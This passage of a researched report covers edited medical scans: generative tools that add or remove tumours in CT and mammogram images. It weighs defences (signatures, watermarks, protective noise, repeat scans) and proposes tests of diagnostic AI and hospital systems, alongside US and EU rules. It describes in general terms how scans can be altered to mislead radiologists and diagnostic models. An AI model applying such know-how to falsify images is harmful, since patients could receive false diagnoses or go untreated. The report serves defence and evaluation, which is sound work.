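The last row depends on how the recipient treats a missing signature. The standard doesn't require devices to sign images, so most genuine scans may have no signature, and an attacker can delete the signature from a scan that has one. In Diagnostic Imaging, the security researcher Desjardins therefore calls for receiving systems to check signatures routinely and to warn users when one is missing or can't be verified.

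Legitimate processing also breaks signatures, because compressing a scan, reducing its noise or shrinking it for a diagnostic model changes the pixels. The processing program could sign its own output, but the hospital would then have to trust that program as well as the scanner. Keeping the signed original and checking it just before processing would be safer. Without either measure, signatures could cause as many false alarms as detectors do.

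The standard also still permits two old hash methods, MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. This weakness would mainly help someone who could prepare both files before the scanner signed one. It would not let an intruder easily replace a scan that was already signed.

A failed signature check shows that a file has changed, but it can't recover the original. Eichelberg and colleagues cite official advice to keep backups disconnected from the systems they protect. A hospital with a copy from before the attack could restore the scan. It could also defeat the extortion scheme by checking every signature and replacing only the files that fail.

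Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some PACS suppliers offered signatures, but that the team had never seen a PACS using them. According to Desjardins, one reason is that manufacturers haven't implemented most of the security features in the standard. In March 2026, RSNA was still recommending that scanners automatically attach signatures linked to the technologist who took the image. This suggests that signing is not yet routine, though it doesn't establish how many hospitals use signatures today.

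### Watermarks and protective noise

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels. In one simple version, the scanner sets the last binary digit of every pixel value to match a secret pattern, which changes the brightness by at most one step. CT-GAN fills a blank of 4,096 voxels without knowing the pattern, so about half of their last digits, or 2,048, would be wrong. These errors would show that someone had edited the scan. They would also show where, which a signature on the whole file can't do.

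A watermark delicate enough to reveal a small edit also breaks when software compresses or resizes the image. A sturdier one would survive those changes but might miss the edit. An attacker who learned the secret pattern could write it back into the edited region. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical devices or products that used watermarks, perhaps because the added signal might interfere with diagnosis. RSNA recommends invisible watermarks that contain ownership or identity data, which would help trace an image but would not necessarily reveal a change to it.

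A different idea is to add noise that spoils later edits. Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues (2024), in *MITS-GAN*, trained a generator to make a protected copy of each CT slice that looks like the original but causes CT-GAN to leave visible damage. This turns a noise attack against the attacker's own network. As they describe it, training the generator amounts to minimising:

$$L_G = L_{\text{real}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(x^{p}) - x^{p} \rVert_2^2$$

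Here *x*<sup>p</sup> is the protected slice and *M(x*<sup>p</sup>*)* is that slice after CT-GAN edits it. The first term is small when a discriminator accepts the protected slice as an original. The second rewards the generator for making the edited slice differ as much as possible from the protected one, and α sets this term's weight. The paper's printed formula gives this term the opposite sign, but the text is clear that training should increase the difference.

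Pasqualino and colleagues compared protected scans with the originals in the square that CT-GAN edits. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was 26.7 decibels before editing and 11.3 after, which corresponds to a typical error of about 27% of the brightness range. With TAFIM, an earlier method designed to protect photographs of faces, the ratio after editing was 18.5.

These figures don't show that a radiologist would notice the damage, because nobody tested radiologists. The comparison also doesn't include unprotected scans edited with CT-GAN. Adding a tumour makes a square differ from the original even without protection, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the protective noise.

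The protective noise may also cause diagnostic errors. Across the whole image, protected scans typically differed from the originals by about 4% of the brightness range (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.9 decibels). Joel and colleagues made a CT classifier reverse most of its answers with changes of only 0.4%. They computed those changes specifically to mislead the classifier, so the protective noise might do much less damage, but Pasqualino and colleagues didn't test a diagnostic model on protected scans.

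Pasqualino and colleagues designed the protection against CT-GAN and did not test it against any other editor. An attacker could use a different one, or perhaps train a new one on protected scans. The researchers suggest adding the protection in the background after the scan, but an intruder who wants to change the diagnosis will try to edit the scan before the radiologist reads it, possibly before the protection is in place. If the scanner signs its images, adding the protective noise afterward would also invalidate the signature. The researchers leave use in real hospitals to future work.

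### Earlier scans, repeat scans and biopsies

Doctors rarely rely on one image for everything, and other evidence can contradict an edited scan. This evidence works differently for injections and removals.

An earlier scan gives little protection against the injection of a fake tumour, but it can help against the removal of a real one if the tumour was already visible, since a mass that has vanished needs an explanation. If the cancer is new, the earlier scan and the edited one will both look healthy.

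A repeat scan is a better test for an injected nodule. If a large nodule is missing from a second scan taken a few days later, disease is unlikely to explain its appearance in the first. The second scan should come from a different hospital, or at least a separate system, because an intruder who still has access could edit both. Mirsky and colleagues found they could adapt CT-GAN to control a nodule's size, which would let an attacker simulate growth from one scan to the next. Follow-up scans on the same network might then seem to confirm the false diagnosis.

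A biopsy examines tissue, which an attacker can't change by editing a file. If an attacker had added a fake tumour to a patient's scan, the biopsy would find no cancer, though doctors might at first suspect that the needle had missed. By then, the patient would have had an invasive procedure and perhaps weeks of fear. Not every patient has a biopsy before treatment. Mirsky and colleagues warn that doctors may treat some conditions based on a scan alone, and that other tests can miss certain lesions even when they are real.

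If an edit successfully hides a cancer, doctors may have no reason to order a biopsy or a repeat scan. The patient gets a normal result, and the cancer grows untreated until symptoms appear or the next screening finds it. Clinical checks are therefore weakest when delay does the most harm. A signature check would help more because a hospital could run it on every scan, including those that look healthy.

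An insurer can protect itself by getting the scan directly from the hospital instead of from the claimant, and by arranging an independent examination. The examination works well for a lasting condition but is less useful for an injury that could have healed by then, because the original scan may be the only remaining evidence.

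## How should clinical AI be tested against edited scans?

Suppose researchers add convincing tumours to 100 healthy scans, and a diagnostic model reports cancer in 90 of them. The model is 10% accurate against the patient labels, which describe the patients' actual condition, and 90% accurate against the image labels, which describe what the scans now show. Both figures are correct, but a developer would have to make the model report fewer of the tumours to raise the first and more of them to raise the second.

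Scoring models only against patient labels rewards bad models. On 100 scans of cancer-free patients with tumours added, a program that never reports cancer would score 100%. A model that notices only 60 of the tumours would score 40%, compared with 10% for a model that notices 90, even though the weaker model would presumably also miss many real cancers that look the same. Including scans with erased tumours doesn't fix this. On an equal mix of the two kinds of edit, a program that guesses at random would score about 50%, and a model that read every image correctly would score 0.

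Scoring a model against labels that record what each image shows measures how accurately it reads scans, but not the harm to patients. A model with a perfect score would report cancer in every healthy person whose scan an attacker had convincingly edited to show it.

The diagnostic model and the system around it therefore need separate tests, although none of the studies described so far makes this distinction. The surrounding system includes the radiologist and any signature check, tampering detector or earlier scan.

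| | Test of the model | Test of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model read the pixels correctly? | Does anyone or anything notice that the pixels are not authentic? |
| Right response to a painted-in tumour | Report the tumour | Stop the scan and get the original or a new one |
| Right response to an erased tumour | Report no tumour | The same |
| Right response to a genuine scan | The correct diagnosis | Let it through |
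| What to measure | Sensitivity and specificity by image label | The shares of edited and of genuine scans that the system stops |

The number of wrong diagnoses depends on both. If an attacker edits *N* scans, the system stops a share *d* of them, and the model gives the attacker's diagnosis on a share *r* of the rest, the number is:

$$W = N\,(1-d)\,r$$

If a detection system stops 80 of 100 scans with injected tumours, and the diagnostic model reports 90% of the visible tumours in the other 20, there are 18 wrong diagnoses. Raising the model's reporting rate to 95% would increase that number to 19, while stopping 95 scans instead of 80 would reduce it to between four and five. A more accurate model brings *r*, the share of visible tumours it reports, closer to 1, so the safe way to reduce the harm is to raise *d*, the share of injected scans the system stops.

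### Edits as a test of how a model reads

Researchers already edit scans to find weaknesses in medical AI before patients depend on it. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to change one finding while holding others fixed. Their program takes two masks. The edit mask marks where the written instruction applies, and the keep mask marks a region the program restores to the original at every step. The area outside both masks can adjust slightly so the edit has no visible border.

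The keep mask matters because some findings usually occur together. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so an editing model trained on ordinary X-rays may erase the drain along with the collapse.

Pérez-García and colleagues tested a classifier trained to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. It was 99.1% accurate on ordinary test images. They then erased the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive X-rays but left features typical of the collection, such as the printed side markers. The classifier called only 5.5% of the edited X-rays negative, so it had evidently learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease. A second classifier, trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same collection, scored 74.4% on ordinary test images and 76.0% on the edited ones.

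These edits are removal attacks in everything but intent, and they show how misleading patient labels can be. The patients did have COVID-19, so judged by those labels, the first classifier was right on 94.5% of the edited X-rays and the second on only 24%. The first would look almost immune to removal, but only because it relied so little on the lungs.

An experiment on collapsed lungs had a similar result. Only 1% of the X-rays in the dataset showed a chest drain without a collapsed lung, which left 16 such images in the real test set. Editing produced 628 more. One classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% on the ordinary test to 17.9% on the edited images, because it had learned to treat the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. Accuracy fell less, from 93.7% to 81.7%, for a classifier that had also learned to outline the collapsed lung and the drain.

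The more robust classifier in each experiment served as a control. If the editing had left flaws that would confuse any model, that classifier should have failed too. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because one model may react to a flaw that another ignores.

Another experiment shows how much the editing method can affect test results. Pérez-García and colleagues added fluid to healthy lungs in X-rays and measured how closely a program's outlines of the lungs matched the true ones, with 100 being a perfect match. The program scored 95.5 on the original X-rays, 93.9 after editing with RadEdit, and 80.1 after editing with LANCE, which uses no masks. The program and the requested disease were the same in both edited sets, so LANCE caused most of the larger drop by moving the borders of the lungs. A developer who tested only with LANCE might have blamed the program.

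The researchers discarded edits that another AI model scored poorly, and they acknowledge that this scoring may be biased. They also warn that a drop in accuracy on edited images may reflect bad edits rather than how a diagnostic model would perform in a hospital.

Later work has extended the method to general-purpose tools. For example, the Nano-Banana experiment added harmless scars to chest X-rays, and Gurram tested vision-language models on images with lesions erased. In Gurram's test, as in the COVID-19 experiment, the model that relied most closely on the image was the easiest to mislead by removing a finding. A good result on such a stress test is therefore evidence that a model reads images soundly, but not that it is secure against attack.

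### Training a model on edited scans

In adversarial training against noise, the correct label for an attacked image is obvious, because noise changes neither the image label nor the patient label. An edited lesion can make the two labels differ, so developers have to choose which one to train on.

If edited training images keep the patient's true label, so that the model learns to keep its original answer after an edit, the model receives pictures of tumours labelled healthy. The Pittsburgh test set, for example, has 74 cancer images and 364 cancer-free ones. Suppose a training set had the same proportions, with every cancer visible, and developers added one perfectly edited copy of each image. The images showing a tumour would then be 74 real cancers, labelled as cancer, and 364 painted ones, labelled healthy. The images showing no tumour would be 364 unedited healthy ones and 74 labelled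 as cancer from which the tumour had been removed.

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{tumour visible}) = \frac{74}{74+364} = 0.17 \qquad P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{no tumour visible}) = \frac{74}{364+74} = 0.17$$

The model can do no better than to give every image a score of 0.17. Editing the tumour would then no longer change the score, but the model would miss every real cancer at a threshold of 0.5.

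Fewer edited copies would do less damage. With one painted tumour for every ten healthy images, the first probability is about 0.67, so the model would still report clear cancers, but with less confidence, and it might start to miss borderline ones. Training against noise similarly made the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested miss real changes.

Real edits are imperfect, so a model trained to give the patient's true diagnosis from edited scans can learn that a tumour surrounded by a generator's noise pattern means a healthy patient. It might still be accurate on genuine scans, but its diagnoses of edited scans would depend on detecting tampering. Like other tampering detectors, it would probably do worse on edits from an unfamiliar generator.

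Shandong Wu, the Pittsburgh study's senior author, proposed a different approach in a 2021 press release from UPMC, the medical centre that supplied the mammograms. He described adversarial training as generating edited images in advance and teaching the model that "these images are manipulated". This gives the model a third possible answer besides cancer and no cancer, so it doesn't have to call a visible tumour healthy. Wu said his team was exploring this approach, and the release gives no results.

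Wu's version also depends on traces of the edit. In the example above, 364 of the 438 tumour images are manipulated, so a model that found no traces would tend to call every tumour manipulated. It would also tend to accept scans with erased cancers, because most healthy-looking images are genuine. But its mistakes would be less dangerous and easier to notice. A real cancer marked as manipulated should lead to a repeat scan, whereas one marked as healthy may get no follow-up. Developers could also count how often the model marks genuine scans as manipulated.

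The remaining choice is to use the image label, which counts a tumour added by editing as cancer. Developers usually do this when they enlarge a dataset with synthetic examples. It may slightly improve how well the model reads scans, but it doesn't protect against edits and could make the model respond to them more reliably.

### A fairer test of the model

No experiment described so far meets all the conditions below. These conditions are inferred from the gaps in those experiments and are not an established protocol, but Zhou and colleagues call for some of them: larger and external datasets, other diagnostic models, and a study of how edited images affect radiologists' diagnoses.

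Researchers should report success rates for injection and removal separately, at the threshold the clinic would use. If one image in every 100 showed cancer, the Pittsburgh results would give a combined success rate of 65.8%, which would hide the 95.5% success rate for removal.

The people who build the generator should have no access to the target model's weights, scores or training images, and should train it on scans from other hospitals. Otherwise, the edits may contain patterns that affect only that model, as they may have done in Pittsburgh. A second generator, built with full access to the model, would show the worst case. If it did much better than the first, the hospital would know that keeping the model secret offers some protection. The test should also include at least one ready-made text-guided editor, because an attacker may well prefer using one to training a GAN.

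Each edited scan needs two controls: a copy redrawn by the same generator without the edit and, as in Gurram's test, an edit of the same size in a harmless place. If the model changes its answer on either control, the editing process may be responsible. Some generators may need separate training to make unedited copies, and researchers should check that these copies are about as blurred as the edits.

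Clinicians should confirm what each edited scan shows, which the Pittsburgh radiologists did not do. At least three clinicians could read every edited scan, mixed with genuine ones, without knowing which are edited. The majority reading would become the scan's label.

Suppose researchers inject tumours into 100 scans and the clinicians see a tumour in 80. The model reports cancer in 60 of those 80 and in 5 of the other 20. The raw success rate is 65%, but it combines three different results:

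- The attacker's tool failed on 20 scans, which says nothing about the model.
- The model missed 20 of the 80 visible tumours, so its sensitivity to them was 75%.
- It reported cancer in 5 scans where clinicians saw none. If that is more than its usual number of false alarms, the edits may be acting partly like a noise attack.

Testers should run the same edited scans through several models, including products that hospitals use, to distinguish edits that resemble disease from those that exploit a quirk of one model. The scans should come from several hospitals and makes of scanner, because results from one site may not hold elsewhere.

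The scans should also be at full resolution. The original Pittsburgh mammograms had pixels 0.07 mm apart. After Zhou and colleagues shrank them, the spacing was between 0.13 and 0.17 mm, so a calcium speck 0.2 mm wide would cover one or two pixels instead of about three. Even before any editing, shrinking may therefore have hidden some of the cancers that appeared as calcifications. An attacker would also have to return a full-size file to the archive, and so produce or preserve finer detail than the experiment required. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future GANs may make larger images that are even harder to recognise as fake. The test would have to measure whether today's tools can do so at full size.

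Researchers also need about 140 independent patients in each direction to estimate a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, but the main CT-GAN experiment had 30.

### Testing the system around the model

The system test should use whole examinations, because doctors diagnose patients rather than single images. A screening mammogram usually has two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. If an attacker edits both views of one breast, the result depends on how the clinic combines them. The table applies the Pittsburgh success rates to each view and treats the two views as independent.

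| When the clinic recalls the patient | Injection succeeds | Removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| If either view looks positive | 88% | 91% |
| Only if both views look positive | 43% | Over 99% |

The views aren't independent, because a cancer that is easy to see in one is often easy to see in the other. A radiologist might also notice that a tumour appears at inconsistent positions. The figures show only how much the rule could matter. Researchers would have to edit complete examinations to find the true rates.

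The test should include some patients with earlier scans and some without. Comparing a scan with an earlier one can expose the removal of a finding, and a test without earlier scans would miss those removals. If every patient had earlier scans, the test would overstate the protection for people having their first examination.

Clinicians should work with the AI during the test, as they would in practice. The Pittsburgh and CT-GAN experiments tested radiologists and AI separately, so they don't show how a radiologist responds when the model's output matches what an edited image appears to show. A match might make a false diagnosis more convincing. If the edit were flawed and the model's output didn't match it, the radiologist might look again. Researchers could measure both effects by having clinicians read comparable sets of genuine and edited scans, with and without the model's output.

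As in the CT-GAN experiment, the clinicians should read the first round of scans without knowing that the test concerns tampering, and the second round after a warning. Most of the scans in both rounds should be genuine, so that the test also measures false alarms.

Researchers could run these tests on a copy of the hospital's system with stored scans, so that no patient's care depends on them. They would insert edited files at different points, such as between the scanner and the archive or inside the archive, and record which safeguard, if any, stops each file. They should also record how staff respond, because a signature check that displays a warning is of little use if staff routinely dismiss it or if nobody knows where to find the original scan.

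### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, many new medical devices have had to meet cybersecurity requirements by law since March 2023. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber-attacks. Manufacturers must plan for weaknesses that emerge after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of the device's software components.

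*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to meet these duties, though its recommendations are not binding. The current version dates from 3 February 2026. According to the regulatory-affairs society RAPS, the FDA reissued it partly to match its new quality-management rules.

Several recommendations in the FDA's guidance on device security apply to altered scans. The FDA intends to assess devices against security objectives that include authenticity, and it lists devices with AI among those the guidance may cover. It advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter data in transit, and to verify the integrity of all incoming data. It notes that cryptographic checks, such as signatures, show that data is unaltered but not that it is valid.

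According to the same guidance, nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyber incident from past events, so manufacturers should consider how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. By that reasoning, manufacturers should not leave edited scans out of a risk assessment just because there are no confirmed cases in patient care.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers show their safeguards work against the threats they have identified, try malformed and unexpected inputs, and have testers attempt to break in. Test reports should state who did the testing and how independent the testers were of the developers. Testing should continue at regular intervals after release, for example once a year.

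This could cover much of the system test, provided the manufacturer has listed altered scans as a threat. But the recommended tests don't specifically include measuring a model's diagnoses on edited scans. Checks for malformed data probably wouldn't catch a well-made edit, since it is a valid image file with ordinary pixel values.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and how the developer measured this. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their safeguards must also deal with adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs meant to lead a model into a mistake.

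Whether a convincing edit is such an input again depends on the label. If the label describes what the image shows, a model that reports a painted-in tumour has made no mistake. The broader duty seems to fit better, because someone who alters scans through an unprotected archive exploits a weakness to change the model's output. This is a plain reading of the text, not a court's or regulator's interpretation. The article sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, but leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

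These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the law firm Cobalt, the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were postponed to 2 August 2028 because technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines are still unfinished. The rules will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

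The requirements for medical devices could still change before 2028. The provisional Omnibus deal of May 2026 kept AI medical devices in the high-risk category. However, a separate proposal from December 2025, still pending after the deal, would make the EU's medical-device rules the main framework for them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Under that proposal, medical devices would stay within the AI Act but be exempt from its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Those requirements include Article 15, which would apply to medical AI again only if the Commission adopted further legislation.
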